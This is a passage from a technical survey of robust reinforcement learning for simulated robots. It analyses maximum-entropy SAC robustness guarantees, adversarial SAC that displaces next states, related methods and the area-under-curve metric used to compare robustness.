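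Computing the best adapted policy for every possible attack is impractical for a simulated robot. Schott and colleagues instead use a slowly updated copy of the current policy and a critic that takes the attack's magnitude as an extra input. At each step, the algorithm checks 40 magnitudes for the largest one that satisfies the condition. It then draws the actual magnitude at random, usually below that limit.

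Schott and colleagues tested their method on HalfCheetah with three seeds, starting from a trained SAC policy. Training with κ = 0.6 gave the best results over a wide range of attack strengths, while policies trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. These attacks changed only the robot's observations. They tried attacks on the dynamics only in a small grid world, where standard robust planning was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while their method reached the goal.

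In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) control the adversary by having it maximise the robot's total cost divided by the total squared force. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so doing so raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. They use DDPG rather than SAC, but they train every method with 20 seeds and include a version with random pushes, a comparison missing from many studies of adversarial training.

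On a cart that balances two linked poles, training against a learned adversary led to a lower cost than training with random pushes when a constant side force of 2 acted on the upper pole. The costs were 0.62 and 2.54, a large difference compared with the variation between seeds. When the masses of the poles changed instead, the average costs were 0.89 and 1.28, and the difference could have been due to chance. With a single pole, at the most difficult combination of masses, the cost was 39.2 with random pushes, 19.4 with ordinary DDPG, 16.7 with the learned adversary and 11.8 with domain randomization.

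## How much robustness soft actor-critic has without an adversary

Plain SAC was the baseline in several of these comparisons, but its entropy bonus might already give it some protection. The policy acts partly at random, which often pushes it off course during training, so it gets practice recovering and may learn several ways to do a task. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a link between this bonus and the return under altered dynamics. The guarantee is much weaker than the title suggests, and it does not apply to the usual MuJoCo robots. In the paper's experiments, though, entropy did help when its coefficient α was large.

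### An adversary that changes the rewards

The proof starts with an adversary that changes rewards instead of physics. Suppose it subtracts Δ(a) from the reward of each action a, subject to

log Σ exp(Δ(a)) ≤ ε

where ε is its budget. It can lower one reward a lot or several a little, and raising one reward (a negative Δ) frees some budget for lowering another. For a single decision with α = 1, the lowest expected reward it can cause is

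E[r(a)] + H(π) − ε

In an example from the paper, two actions have rewards 2 and 1. With a budget of 1, a policy that always picks the first action has a worst case of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, because it has no entropy. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy picks the first action 73 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is lower, at 1.73, but its entropy is 0.58, so its worst case is 1.73 + 0.58 − 1 = 1.31. The adversary gains less by attacking the better action when the policy doesn't always choose it.

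Over a longer episode, the rewards, entropies and costs add up. Eysenbach and Levine's formula omits the −ε, but for a fixed ε this doesn't change which policy is best. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) note that earlier versions of this result neglected either the budget or the temperature, and they include both.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested the reward result on four simulated control tasks, where SAC did well under the worst-case reward and ordinary reinforcement learning did not. The worst-case reward in this test is r − log π(a|s), whose average is the return plus the entropy, so they scored SAC on almost exactly what it was trained to maximise.

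### From rewards to dynamics

Let p̃ be the altered dynamics, T the number of steps in an episode, and J(π,p̃) the return, here without discounting. This return equals an average over episodes from the nominal environment, provided that each episode is weighted by how much more or less likely p̃ makes its transitions. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), which gives

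log J(π,p̃) ≥ log T + E[Σ ((1/T) log r − log(p/p̃))]

The expectation uses only nominal dynamics. The term log(p/p̃) lowers the total just as Δ did, so the reward result applies again. The adversary's budget now limits a divergence between the two sets of dynamics:

D(p,p̃) = Σ over steps of log ∬ p(s′|s,a)/p̃(s′|s,a) da ds′

The integrals run over all actions and next states. D is large when a transition that was likely in training is rare under p̃. The uncertainty set contains every p̃ for which D, averaged over the episodes the policy produces in training, is at most ε. The adversary may therefore change the dynamics drastically in a few states or slightly in many.

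With the −ε restored, the theorem becomes

J(π,p̃) ≥ T × exp(J̄(π) − ε) for every p̃ in the set

where J̄(π) is the return plus entropy in the nominal environment, computed with a "pessimistic" reward:

r̄ = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

The second term is the entropy of the next state, which rewards the policy for visiting states where the dynamics are already noisy. Raising the policy's total entropy by one unit offsets a one-unit increase in ε, so a more random policy can have the same guarantee against a larger set, as long as its rewards don't fall.

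The bound would fail without the −ε. If every reward is 1, the return is T under any dynamics, but without ε the right-hand side can be far greater than T. Ashlag and colleagues use constant rewards to prove a broader limit. When rewards are constant, no adversary can change the return, so any bonus that turned the ordinary return into the worst-case return would have to be zero. A bonus that doesn't depend on the reward function, such as entropy, can therefore give a lower bound on the worst-case return but can't give its exact value in general.

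### What the theorem requires

The guarantee concerns r, but the policy must train on a different reward, r̄. Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it is trained on. The two rewards differ greatly when episodes are long. Multiplying the objective by T means the policy has to maximise the sum of log r with a temperature of T, which is 1,000 for the Hopper. At that temperature, the policy would act almost at random.

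In ordinary use, SAC trains on a reward R with temperature α. If the next state is equally noisy everywhere, the guarantee then covers the reward exp(T·R/α), not R itself. With T = 1,000, Stanton and colleagues' α of 0.2 and speed as the reward, a step at 2.001 metres per second would count 148 times as much as a step at 2.000, so this kind of robustness is not useful for a robot.

All rewards must be positive, because otherwise log r is undefined. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this, but it also changes the logarithms and therefore how likely the policy is to choose each action.

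The dynamics must also have finite entropy, which rules out the deterministic physics of MuJoCo. With continuous states and no noise, the entropy of the next state is minus infinity. Making the Hopper heavier would also make D infinite, because it would land in a state that had probability zero in training, and the state it used to reach would have probability zero under the new physics. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the standard mass and friction tests. If the entropy is finite but varies between states, computing r̄ requires a model of the dynamics, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

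Eysenbach and Levine add a lemma about the size of the set:

ε = T × E[H(p̃) + H(π)] ≥ T × E[H(π)]

Here H(p̃) is the entropy of the next state under the adversary's dynamics. The inequality suggests that a policy with higher entropy is robust to more dynamics, but the lemma assumes discrete actions, and entropy can be negative for continuous ones. SAC's usual target entropy, as *FastDSAC* describes, is minus the number of action dimensions. For the Hopper this is −3, which is the entropy of choosing each of its three torques uniformly from an interval of width 0.37, out of a full range of width 2. The lemma's lower bound is then −3T, which is uninformative.

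### How large a shift the bound covers

The paper works through an example with one state variable and one action, both between −10 and 10. The next state is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The adversary shifts its centre by b and widens the standard deviation to √2. According to the paper, the set includes this change if

b²/2 + log(8√π) + log 20 ≤ ε

The two constants sum to 5.65, so a budget of 10 would cover shifts up to 2.95. However, this calculation mistakenly uses 8√π for the Gaussian integral, which equals √(8π). With the correct value, the constants sum to 4.61 and the largest shift covered is 3.28.

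A more serious problem is that this calculation covers only one step. D adds up over the episode, so ε limits the total, which allows ε/T per step on average. The paper's general formula includes this division, but the example omits it. In an episode of 100 steps, an ε of 10 allows an average of 0.1 per step, which is less than the constants alone. No shift of this kind that lasted the whole episode would be covered, however small.

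A larger budget lowers the guaranteed return, so it doesn't help. The policy's entropy is at most log 20, or 3.00 per step, and the next state contributes another 1.42. Their sum is less than the 4.61 that the adversary uses before it shifts anything. With b = 0.5 the shortfall is 0.32 per step, and over 100 steps the guaranteed return shrinks by a factor of e³², more than a trillion. The policy may still do well under such a shift, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

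The example also depends on the adversary widening the noise. If the adversary shifts the centre and leaves the noise unchanged, the cost is infinite on an unbounded state space. But a steady push or a constant slope would cause exactly this kind of shift.

### What happened in the experiments

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that entropy makes policies robust. In one, a simulated arm pushes a puck to a goal. Eysenbach and Levine trained SAC with α = 0.01 and, as a stand-in for ordinary reinforcement learning, ran the same code with α = 0.00001. After training, they put three small blocks across the usual path. The policy trained with more entropy had learned many routes and often got the puck around the blocks, while the other policy almost always hit them.

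They also displaced the puck in a random direction 20 steps into the episode. Every policy did well without the displacement, but only the one trained with the largest α could handle a large one. In another task, where an arm inserts a peg into a hole, they searched for the hole position at which each policy did worst. Both kinds of policy almost always succeeded when the hole could move only slightly. When it could move 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that both failed.

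Adding noise to a policy after training did not have the same effect. In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start and a new obstacle further along, the ordinary policy with added noise could get past the obstacle but also strayed into the penalized regions. The SAC policy had learned to be precise near the start and more random afterwards.

The experiment closest to a dynamics shift changed the masses of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. With a large α, SAC was at least competitive with the action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues. Those methods used the older DDPG algorithm, so Eysenbach and Levine also tried them with larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. These changes made little difference, except that the replacement version with larger networks became the best method on Hopper at high masses. They did not combine action-robust training with SAC, so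 we can't tell from this comparison whether an adversary would have added robustness beyond what the entropy bonus provides.

### Choosing the entropy coefficient

Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appeared only with relatively large entropy coefficients. Whether a coefficient is large depends on the task and the scale of its rewards. They used 0.01 for pushing the puck but 10 for pressing a button with an arm. A result for SAC is therefore hard to interpret without its entropy coefficient, α, and the SAC baseline of Stanton and colleagues may be more or less robust than SAC with a different α.

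The theory gives little help in choosing the temperature, α. In their appendix, Eysenbach and Levine find that raising it shrinks the set of altered rewards that a policy is robust to. Ashlag and colleagues prove, for a related bonus, that raising it enlarges the set. The two papers define the set differently. In Eysenbach and Levine's definition, the adversary has to raise rewards, and by more at higher temperatures. In Ashlag and colleagues' definition, it has a fixed budget for lowering rewards, and a higher temperature lets it concentrate the damage.

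There are also changes that no amount of entropy will help with. Suppose the braking cart has a reward of −v² and no limit on the force. The best maximum-entropy policy then draws its force from a Gaussian centred on the force that stops the cart in one step. Raising α widens the Gaussian without moving its centre, so on average the policy still brakes with k·dt = 1 and still overshoots further with each step when the mass drops below 0.5. To tolerate lower masses, the policy would have to brake more gently, which the entropy bonus does not reward.

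Rewarding entropy can change a policy's average behaviour when some actions lead to failure. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, explain that a policy near a cliff edge has fewer safe actions, so it can collect less entropy without risking a fall. A higher temperature therefore pushes it further from the edge. They trained SAC on a pendulum that earned more reward for leaning towards 40 degrees but was penalised for passing 90. At higher temperatures, the pendulum settled closer to upright and survived stronger noise in its actions.

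The same test on the Hopper used a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as falling. Higher temperatures again made the policy more resistant to noisy actions, but also slowed its gait. Some policies stood still and collected the bonus for staying up. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, or the entropy bonus eventually outweighs it and the policy becomes less safe.

### Tests where entropy did not help

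Ashlag and colleagues repeated the puck experiment with PPO, 25 seeds and a slightly different obstacle. They compared the usual bonus for random actions with a bonus for visiting a wide range of states. The policies trained with the state bonus were substantially more successful when the obstacle blocked the best path. Ashlag and colleagues argue that random actions usually spread the robot's movements around a single route, so one large obstacle can block them all. In a grid maze with small scattered obstacles, both bonuses helped, and the usual one was slightly better.

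These results seem to conflict with the earlier success on the same task, but the algorithms and the methods of choosing α differed. Ashlag and colleagues used the largest bonus that reduced nominal performance by less than 5 per cent. To find a second route, a policy may need more entropy than that bonus produces.

More entropy is not always better either. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) trained PPO to control two chaotic systems and then added noise to its observations. Robustness kept improving with the entropy coefficient on one system, but on the other it improved up to a point and then declined. There is less evidence about altered physics. In *DR-SAC* (2025), plain SAC did worse than a version designed for uncertain dynamics when a pendulum's mass changed, but both had learned from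 a fixed dataset, and the comparison did not isolate the effect of entropy.

A large entropy coefficient α can also stop SAC from learning the task at all. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a choice between two states. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action between −1 and 1 earns −1. With α = 1 and ignoring the small discount, the value of the good state, including entropy, is about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61. The value of the bad state is higher, at about −1 + log 2 = −0.31, because all actions there earn the same reward and the policy can choose uniformly among them. SAC learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one.

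The same thing can happen on realistic robots, which need precise control at a few moments. In their quadrotor experiments, SAC quickly learned to follow a path under simplified dynamics but always failed when they trained it on a more realistic model, on which PPO could succeed.

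## How adversarial soft actor-critic perturbs the next state

Stanton and colleagues added to SAC an adversary that slightly displaces the next state s′ in a stored transition before the critic learns from it. The adversary does not push the robot or change its mass, so the robot always moves in the unaltered simulator. The adversary is not used at deployment.

### Changed physics as a displacement

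Suppose the physics is deterministic, as in MuJoCo. Let f(s,a) be the next state under nominal physics and f̃(s,a) the next state under changed physics. Call the difference between them d:

d(s,a) = f̃(s,a) − f(s,a), so f̃(s,a) = f(s,a) + d(s,a)

The second equation holds for any change in the dynamics because it only rearranges the first. A robot under the changed physics passes through the same states as a robot under nominal physics whose state is shifted by d(s,a) after every step. Kuang and colleagues built a different algorithm on the same observation, that any disturbance in the dynamics eventually takes effect by changing future states.

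For the braking cart, changing the mass from 1 to m gives

d = (1/m − 1)·F·dt

The same force moves a lighter cart further and a heavier one less far. For a foot on a smoother floor, the displacement d is zero while the foot grips and jumps to a nonzero value when it slips. An adversary that chooses d can therefore imitate changes in mass and friction without receiving either as a parameter.

The identity is less general when the dynamics are noisy or depend on the past. Adding d(s,a) to a noisy next state shifts its distribution without widening it. A motor delay makes the next state depend on the previous action, which is not an input to d(s,a).

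### The objective and the three losses

Stanton and colleagues write δ(s,a) for the adversary's displacement and look for

max over π of E[min over ‖δ(s,a)‖ < ε of E[Q(s′ + δ(s,a), a′)]], where a′ ∼ π(·|s′ + δ(s,a))

The outer average is over the states and actions that the policy produces, with next states s′ drawn from the nominal dynamics. The radius ε limits how far the perturbation can move s′.

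The algorithm approximates a solution with three losses. Writing δ for δ(s,a), they are

Critic: L_Q = E[(Q(s,a) − r − γ Q̄(s′ + δ, a′))²]

Policy: L_π = E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a)]

Adversary: L_δ = E[Q(s′ + δ, a′)]

The policy loss is the same as in plain SAC. The critic loss differs because it uses the policy's next action and the target network's estimate for the displaced state. In the earlier Hopper example, a reward of 3 and a next state worth 250 gave a target of 250.5. If the displacement lowers the estimate to 248, the target becomes 3 + 0.99 × 248 = 248.5. The third loss trains the adversary to make the estimate for the displaced state as low as possible.

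The adversary affects the policy only through the critic. Suppose two actions each earn a reward of 3 and lead to states worth 250, but a small displacement lowers the first state's value to 249 and the second's to 235. Plain SAC gives both actions the same target, but with the adversary the targets are 249.5 and 235.7, so the policy learns to prefer the first action, whose result is less sensitive to small errors.

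The estimate Q̄(s′ + δ, a′) comes from a network trained on displaced targets, so the critic approximates the return when the adversary displaces the state after every step. This is the return under the dynamics f + δ, which makes the method suitable for changes that last a whole episode.

The reward r, however, comes from the original transition. The Hopper's reward depends on its forward speed during the step, so if a displacement slows the robot, the target still includes the reward for the original speed. The lower speed affects only the estimate for later steps.

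The published critic loss uses one critic instead of the two in standard SAC, and it omits the entropy bonus that Haarnoja and colleagues include in the target. Stanton and colleagues say they built on SAC and used its standard settings, so they may have left these parts out of the paper for brevity. If their code also omitted the bonus, training would still encourage the policy to act randomly in its current state, but not to reach states where it could later act randomly with little loss of reward.

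### Training without altering the simulator

Displacing the next state usually takes more work than falsifying an observation or an action. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, it requires modifying the environment, while the other two only require changing a vector before passing it on. Adversarial SAC avoids this because the critic's target uses s′ only as a vector of numbers. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) similarly constructs worst-case "virtual" transitions after data collection and uses them only to compute targets.

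The method needs no special simulator and could learn from recordings of a real robot. It also suits SAC's replay buffer better than QARL does, because no earlier adversary influenced the stored s′. The current adversary computes a new perturbation of s′ each time the transition is sampled.

The disadvantage is that the robot never practices with disturbances. The buffer contains only movements under nominal physics, so the critic has to estimate the value of displaced states that the robot may never have visited. Relying on these estimates is reasonable for tiny displacements but riskier for larger ones. In experiments by Tessler and colleagues, one of the two kinds of adversary was effective only when the robot practiced with disturbances.

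### A linear adversary inside a small ball

The adversary is a linear function of the state and action:

u = W·(s,a)

where W is a table of learned weights. For the Hopper, the inputs are eleven state variables and three torques, and the output is a displacement of the eleven state variables, so W has 154 entries. A critic of the size that Stanton and colleagues used has about 70,000 weights.

If u is longer than ε, the algorithm shortens it to length ε:

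δ = u if ‖u‖ ≤ ε, otherwise δ = εu/‖u‖

The length here is the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. Stanton and colleagues set ε to e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. For example, if u has components 0.03 and 0.04, its length is 0.05, and the projection shrinks the components to 0.0040 and 0.0054. Once u is outside the ball, making it longer has no effect, so the adversary can lower the estimate further only by changing u's direction.

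The algorithm normalises each state variable by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. With an ε of 0.0067, the adversary can therefore move one variable by 0.67 per cent of its standard deviation, or all eleven by 0.2 per cent each. These small displacements can accumulate. If nothing counteracts them, 100 displacements in the same direction add up to two thirds of a standard deviation, which takes only 0.8 seconds in the Hopper.

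Using the same weights in every state makes the adversary weaker than the one in the objective, which could choose the worst displacement separately for each state and action. The linear form suits a change in the cart's mass, because the displacement is proportional to the force. It suits slipping less well, because the displacement is zero until the foot loses its grip and then changes abruptly, which a linear function can't represent.

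Stanton and colleagues train two adversaries and pick one at random at the start of each episode, to keep the policy and the adversary from cycling through responses to each other. They took the idea from Vinitsky and colleagues, in whose method the chosen adversary pushes the robot throughout the episode. In adversarial SAC, the choice can only determine which adversary the updates use. Each batch contains transitions from many earlier episodes, so the chosen adversary also displaces states from episodes in which the other one was active. The critic isn't given the adversary's identity, so it probably learns a compromise between the returns under the two adversaries rather than the lower of the two.

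### One full update

The steps below combine the three losses with the parts of standard SAC that the published formulas omit. The order of the gradient steps is one reasonable choice.

1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm picks one of the two adversaries.
2. The policy chooses an action a in state s. The unaltered simulator returns r and s′, and the algorithm stores the transition.
3. The algorithm draws 100 transitions from the buffer. For each one, the adversary computes u from s and a, and the projection gives δ.
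4. The policy draws an action a′ at s′ + δ, and the two target networks estimate its value there. The target is y = r + γ(min(Q̄₁(s′ + δ, a′), Q̄₂(s′ + δ, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′ + δ)).
5. Each critic takes a gradient step that brings Q(s,a) closer to y.
6. The policy takes a gradient step on its own loss, using the original states s.
7. The adversary takes a gradient step that lowers Q(s′ + δ, a′), while the critics and the policy stay fixed.
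8. The target networks move 0.5 per cent of the way towards the critics.

The algorithm then repeats from step 2 until the episode ends. After training, it keeps only the policy, so the method adds no computation on the robot.

### Which masses the radius covers

Stanton and colleagues say that an exact solution of the max-min problem guarantees the policy's worst-case performance under every shift that the adversary can produce. A point mass gives an idea of how large those shifts are. Suppose a force of 1 acts on a mass of 1 for a time step of 0.05, and one unit of velocity equals one standard deviation. Changing the mass to m displaces the next velocity by

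0.05 × (1/m − 1)

The change in the next velocity stays within the radius of 0.0067 if 1/m is between 0.865 and 1.135, or for masses from about 0.88 to 1.16. Doubling the mass changes the next velocity by 0.025, almost four times the radius, and halving it changes the velocity by 0.05.

The range depends on the force and on how much the velocity normally varies:

| Force | Standard deviation of velocity | Masses covered |
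|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 to 1.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.79 to 1.37 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 to 3.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

The guarantee requires the displacement to stay within the radius for every force the robot uses, so the strongest forces determine which masses the guarantee covers.

A similar estimate works for friction. Suppose each stride needs a sideways force of 0.8 times the robot's weight, but a smoother floor supplies only 0.5 times. This lowers the robot's acceleration by 0.3 × 9.8 = 2.9 metres per second squared. After one Hopper step of 0.008 seconds, its velocity is off by 0.024 metres per second. If the standard deviation is 1 metre per second, this error is 3.5 times the radius.

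Stanton and colleagues test far beyond these ranges, scaling the Ant's mass by a factor of up to about 16 and HalfCheetah's friction by up to about 4. The guarantee also assumes an exact solution, which gradient training of neural networks does not provide. It therefore can't explain how the policies perform at those masses and frictions.

For the braking cart, even an exact solution wouldn't help with a much lighter mass. With a reward of −v² and no limit on the force, braking leaves a speed of |1 − k·dt|·|v|, and the worst displacement adds ε. This total is lowest at k·dt = 1 for any ε, so the best policy still stops the cart in one step and still fails when the mass falls below 0.5. The ball has the same radius for every action, but the error from a wrong mass grows with the force. Making the adversary's limit proportional to the force would favor gentler braking.

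The method could still help a robot that can fall. For the Hopper, the value of a state drops sharply near the tilt limit that ends the episode. Displaced targets discourage the policy from passing close to this limit, and the extra margin could help whatever causes the robot to tilt.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* that training against small displacements makes policies more conservative even when the real change exceeds the radius. Their PPO-based algorithm searches for the worst nearby next state in ten gradient steps. With a radius of 0.003, it earned more reward than plain PPO on a simulated cart and pole at 0.2 to 0.52 times the nominal mass. The two did about equally well at the other masses tested, from 0.68 to 1.8 times nominal. Each result averages only four training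 runs, but the results suggest that the benefit can extend beyond the changes a small radius covers.

### Moving the robot or deceiving the policy

Displacing the next state resembles an attack on the robot's sensors, but the two lead to different targets. In adversarial SAC, the critic's target contains

Q(s′ + δ, a′), where a′ ∼ π(·|s′ + δ)

If an adversary falsifies only the observation, the target contains

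Q(s′, a′), where a′ ∼ π(·|s′ + δ)

The policy receives s′ + δ whether the attack changes the dynamics or the observation, but the robot is actually in that state only when the dynamics change. Stanton and colleagues say their work covers attacks on observations and dynamics, but their published losses displace the next state in both places where it appears, so the losses model only a change in dynamics.

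The braking cart shows that a real displacement can call for a stronger correction than a false observation does. Suppose the cart is at rest and the displacement is 0.1. If the displacement is real, the cart is now moving at 0.1, and the policy with k·dt = 1 stops it in the next step, while the gentler policy with k·dt = 0.6 leaves a speed of 0.04. If only the observation is wrong, the cart is still at rest, and braking sets it moving backwards at a speed of 0.1 under the stronger policy and 0.06 under the gentler one.

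Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) develop the theory of the second problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They note that models in which the true state changes are better suited to changes in physical parameters such as mass and length. In their three-state example, an adversary makes the policy mistake one state for another. The policy that is best without an adversary then earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward. They also prove that under attacks on observations, there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

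Two later SAC methods deal with false observations. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hard limit on the size of the error with a penalty on the adversary for departing from a distribution of plausible sensor noise, which the designer supplies. In one version, the adversary draws several noisy observations from this distribution and favours the ones that lead the policy to a bad action. The penalty allows for noise with no sharp limit, such as Gaussian noise, but the designer has to know roughly what noise to expect.

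The other method is virtual alternative training (VALT), from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025). It derives the adversary from the policy's own critic, as adversarial SAC does, so the adversary needs no extra steps in the simulator. Unlike adversarial SAC, VALT also perturbs the policy's observations while the policy collects experience.

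On HalfCheetah, the most damaging attack on observations cut plain SAC's average return from 10,985 to −51. With one version of VALT, the return was 4,647 under the worst attack, but only 6,027 with no attack. None of these attacks changed the robot's mass or friction, so the results are weak evidence of how well VALT would handle changed physics. VALT's radii are much larger than adversarial SAC's; for the Hopper, for example, each observed variable can be off by up to 0.075. The radii are not directly comparable, though, because adversarial SAC displaces the state itself rather than the observation.

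### What the designer still has to choose

In Stanton and colleagues' method, the radius, the norm, the scaling of the states and the form of the adversary together define an uncertainty set, even though the method does not need a list of masses or frictions.

The radius ε determines how large a change the policy prepares for. Stanton and colleagues used the same value on every robot and found it difficult to choose one that suited them all. They suggest taking the largest ε that doesn't noticeably lower the return under nominal physics. An engineer can do this without knowing what will change at deployment, but the chosen ε reflects only how much pessimism is possible before the nominal return drops, so it may be too small for the change that occurs.

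The norm determines how the adversary can divide its budget among the state variables. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, derive the worst displacement for two kinds of limit. With an L2 limit of ε, it is

−ε∇V/‖∇V‖

where V is the value of a state and ∇V its gradient. If each variable has its own limit of ε instead, the worst displacement moves every variable by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the value. For a gradient of (3, 4), the first displacement lowers the value by about 5ε and the second by about 7ε. In the Hopper, with eleven variables, separate limits allow a displacement up to 3.3 times as long as the L2 limit does.

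The scaling determines how large a physical change the radius ε allows. If the standard deviation of the forward speed rises from 0.5 to 2 metres per second as the robot learns to run, the same ε allows a change in speed four times as large. If a variable hardly varies in training, the adversary can change it very little in physical units, even if altered physics would affect it strongly. A change in mass alters velocities first, and positions only through those velocities. In a single Hopper step, a change of 0.01 metres per second in velocity moves the body by less than 0.0001 metres. The ball still allows the adversary to shift a joint's position without changing its velocity, which no change in mass could do.

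The adversary's form determines which displacements within the ball it can choose. Lutter and colleagues treat disturbances to the state, the action, the observation and the physical parameters separately. They argue that a single adversary with a disturbance set large enough to cover all four would ignore the structure of the real errors and make the policy too conservative. A linear adversary with a small radius reduces this problem but covers fewer of the changes that could occur.

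Data can help with some of these choices. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) study robots that plan in a state space learned from camera images. Two nearby points in this space may represent physically incompatible situations, so Seo and Bajcsy replace ordinary distance with a measure based on the learned model's predictions. They also exclude states unlike the training data and set the size of the uncertainty set with conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating such sets on data. On a real robot arm, a safety filter built this way reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

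This approach depends on data in which the unobserved conditions vary, such as the amount of oil on a spatula. Adversarial SAC trains in a simulator with one mass and one set of friction coefficients, so its data can show how much the robot's speed varies from one stride to the next, but not how much heavier the robot might become.

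## What adversarial soft actor-critic achieved on five simulated robots

The guarantee covers only small changes in mass and friction, so the case for adversarial SAC depends on experiments. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues presented theirs at a workshop on the control of uncertain systems at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Their adversary made policies more tolerant of changed mass and friction on three simulated robots but not on the other two.

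### Five robots and one set of settings

The robots were the Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Ant, HalfCheetah and a Humanoid. Stanton and colleagues removed the external-force readings from the states of the Ant and the Humanoid because those readings were always zero. They trained ten seeds each of plain SAC, SAC with the linear adversary, and SAC with random noise in place of the adversary's displacement, then tested the policies with changed mass or friction.

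The noise baseline shows whether the displacement has to be harmful or whether any small disturbance of the critic's targets would do.

Stanton and colleagues used the same amount of computation to tune each kind of agent, so extra tuning doesn't explain the adversary's advantage. They also required one set of settings to work on all five robots, which is demanding because the same radius has to suit both a Hopper with 11 state variables and an Ant with 27.

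### Three robots improved and two did not

The table summarizes the tests. The largest scales are approximate because Stanton and colleagues published the curves only as plots.

| Robot | Largest mass scale | Largest friction scale | Adversarial SAC against plain SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 2 | More robust in both tests |
| Walker | 2 | 4 | More robust in both tests |
| Ant | 16 | 2 | More robust in both tests |
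| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4 | No improvement |
| Humanoid | 2 | 4 | No improvement |

On the Hopper, Walker and Ant, the policies trained with the adversary earned higher returns over a wider range of masses and frictions. Their returns under nominal physics were about the same as plain SAC's and appeared to vary less between seeds. These gains are therefore less likely than RARL's and RACER's to have come from better learning.

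The paper shades one standard deviation on each side of its curves but reports no significance tests. With ten seeds per method, a gap of one standard deviation between two averages is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so curves with overlapping bands can still differ reliably. A smaller gap at any single mass or friction is weak evidence of a difference.

HalfCheetah and the Humanoid were also the only two robots on which the adversary noticeably affected learning speed. Stanton and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to the difficulty of finding one radius that works for every robot and every kind of change.

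Zouitine and colleagues offer another possible reason why HalfCheetah gains little. In their benchmark, domain randomization did about as well on HalfCheetah in the worst case as the max-min method M2TD3. They suggest that HalfCheetah is naturally well balanced even when mass or friction changes, so it needs cautious training less. HalfCheetah may also gain little because its episodes don't end when it falls over, though nobody has tested this. Displaced targets can teach the Hopper to avoid the tilt that ends its episode, but HalfCheetah has no such limit. Neither explanation works for the Humanoid, which falls easily and whose episodes end when it falls.

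### The area under a robustness curve

To compare methods with a single number, Stanton and colleagues use the area under the robustness curve. If G(z) is a policy's average return when the mass or friction scale is z, the area is

h = ∫ G(z) dz

over the range of scales tested. They estimate it with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring test points with straight lines. Relative AUC is this area divided by plain SAC's area, so a value above 1 means a higher average return over the range.

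Suppose plain SAC earns 4,000, 1,000 and 500 at mass scales of 1, 1.5 and 2, and adversarial SAC earns 3,600, 2,400 and 1,000. The areas are

Plain SAC: 0.5 × (4,000 + 1,000)/2 + 0.5 × (1,000 + 500)/2 = 1,625

Adversarial SAC: 0.5 × (3,600 + 2,400)/2 + 0.5 × (2,400 + 1,000)/2 = 2,350

The relative AUC is 2,350/1,625 = 1.45, even though adversarial SAC does slightly worse at the nominal mass.

Stanton and colleagues prefer the area under the curve (AUC) to the worst-case return because it depends less on the range of scales tested. If both policies fell almost immediately at scales of 3 and 4 and earned only 50, including those scales would make the worst case 50 for both and hide the difference between them. The relative AUC would rise only from 1.45 to 1.50, because returns near zero add little area.

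This argument holds only if a failed policy earns almost nothing, but a Hopper that stands still earns about 1,000 per episode. If both policies stood still at every scale above 2, extending the tests to a scale of 6 would add about 4,000 to each area and lower the relative AUC to 1.13. The range also matters when it is too narrow to include the failures. Between scales of 1 and 1.5, the relative AUC in the example is only 1.20.

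Performance with a lighter robot or a smoother floor has little effect on the area. Halving the mass covers half a unit of the horizontal axis, while doubling it covers a whole unit. When the tests run up to a mass scale of 16, as they do for the Ant, scales below 1 take up at most 6 per cent of the range. Yet a lighter body made the braking cart overshoot, and a smoother floor makes feet slip. The paper's general formula includes a weight for each scale, which could be set to give halving and doubling equal importance, but the experiments use the same weight along the whole axis.

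The area under the curve does not distinguish robustness from skill either. A policy that earned 45 per cent more than plain SAC at every mass would also have a relative AUC of 1.45, although its return would fall by the same proportion as plain SAC's. The full curves are better evidence than the ratios because they show that the two methods earn similar returns under nominal physics.

The AUC is also an average, whereas adversarial SAC optimizes the worst case, so a relative AUC above 1 doesn't show that the worst case improved. In Zouitine and colleagues' benchmark, RARL beat plain TD3 in the worst case on all five robots but had a lower average return on three.

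### What happened at other radii

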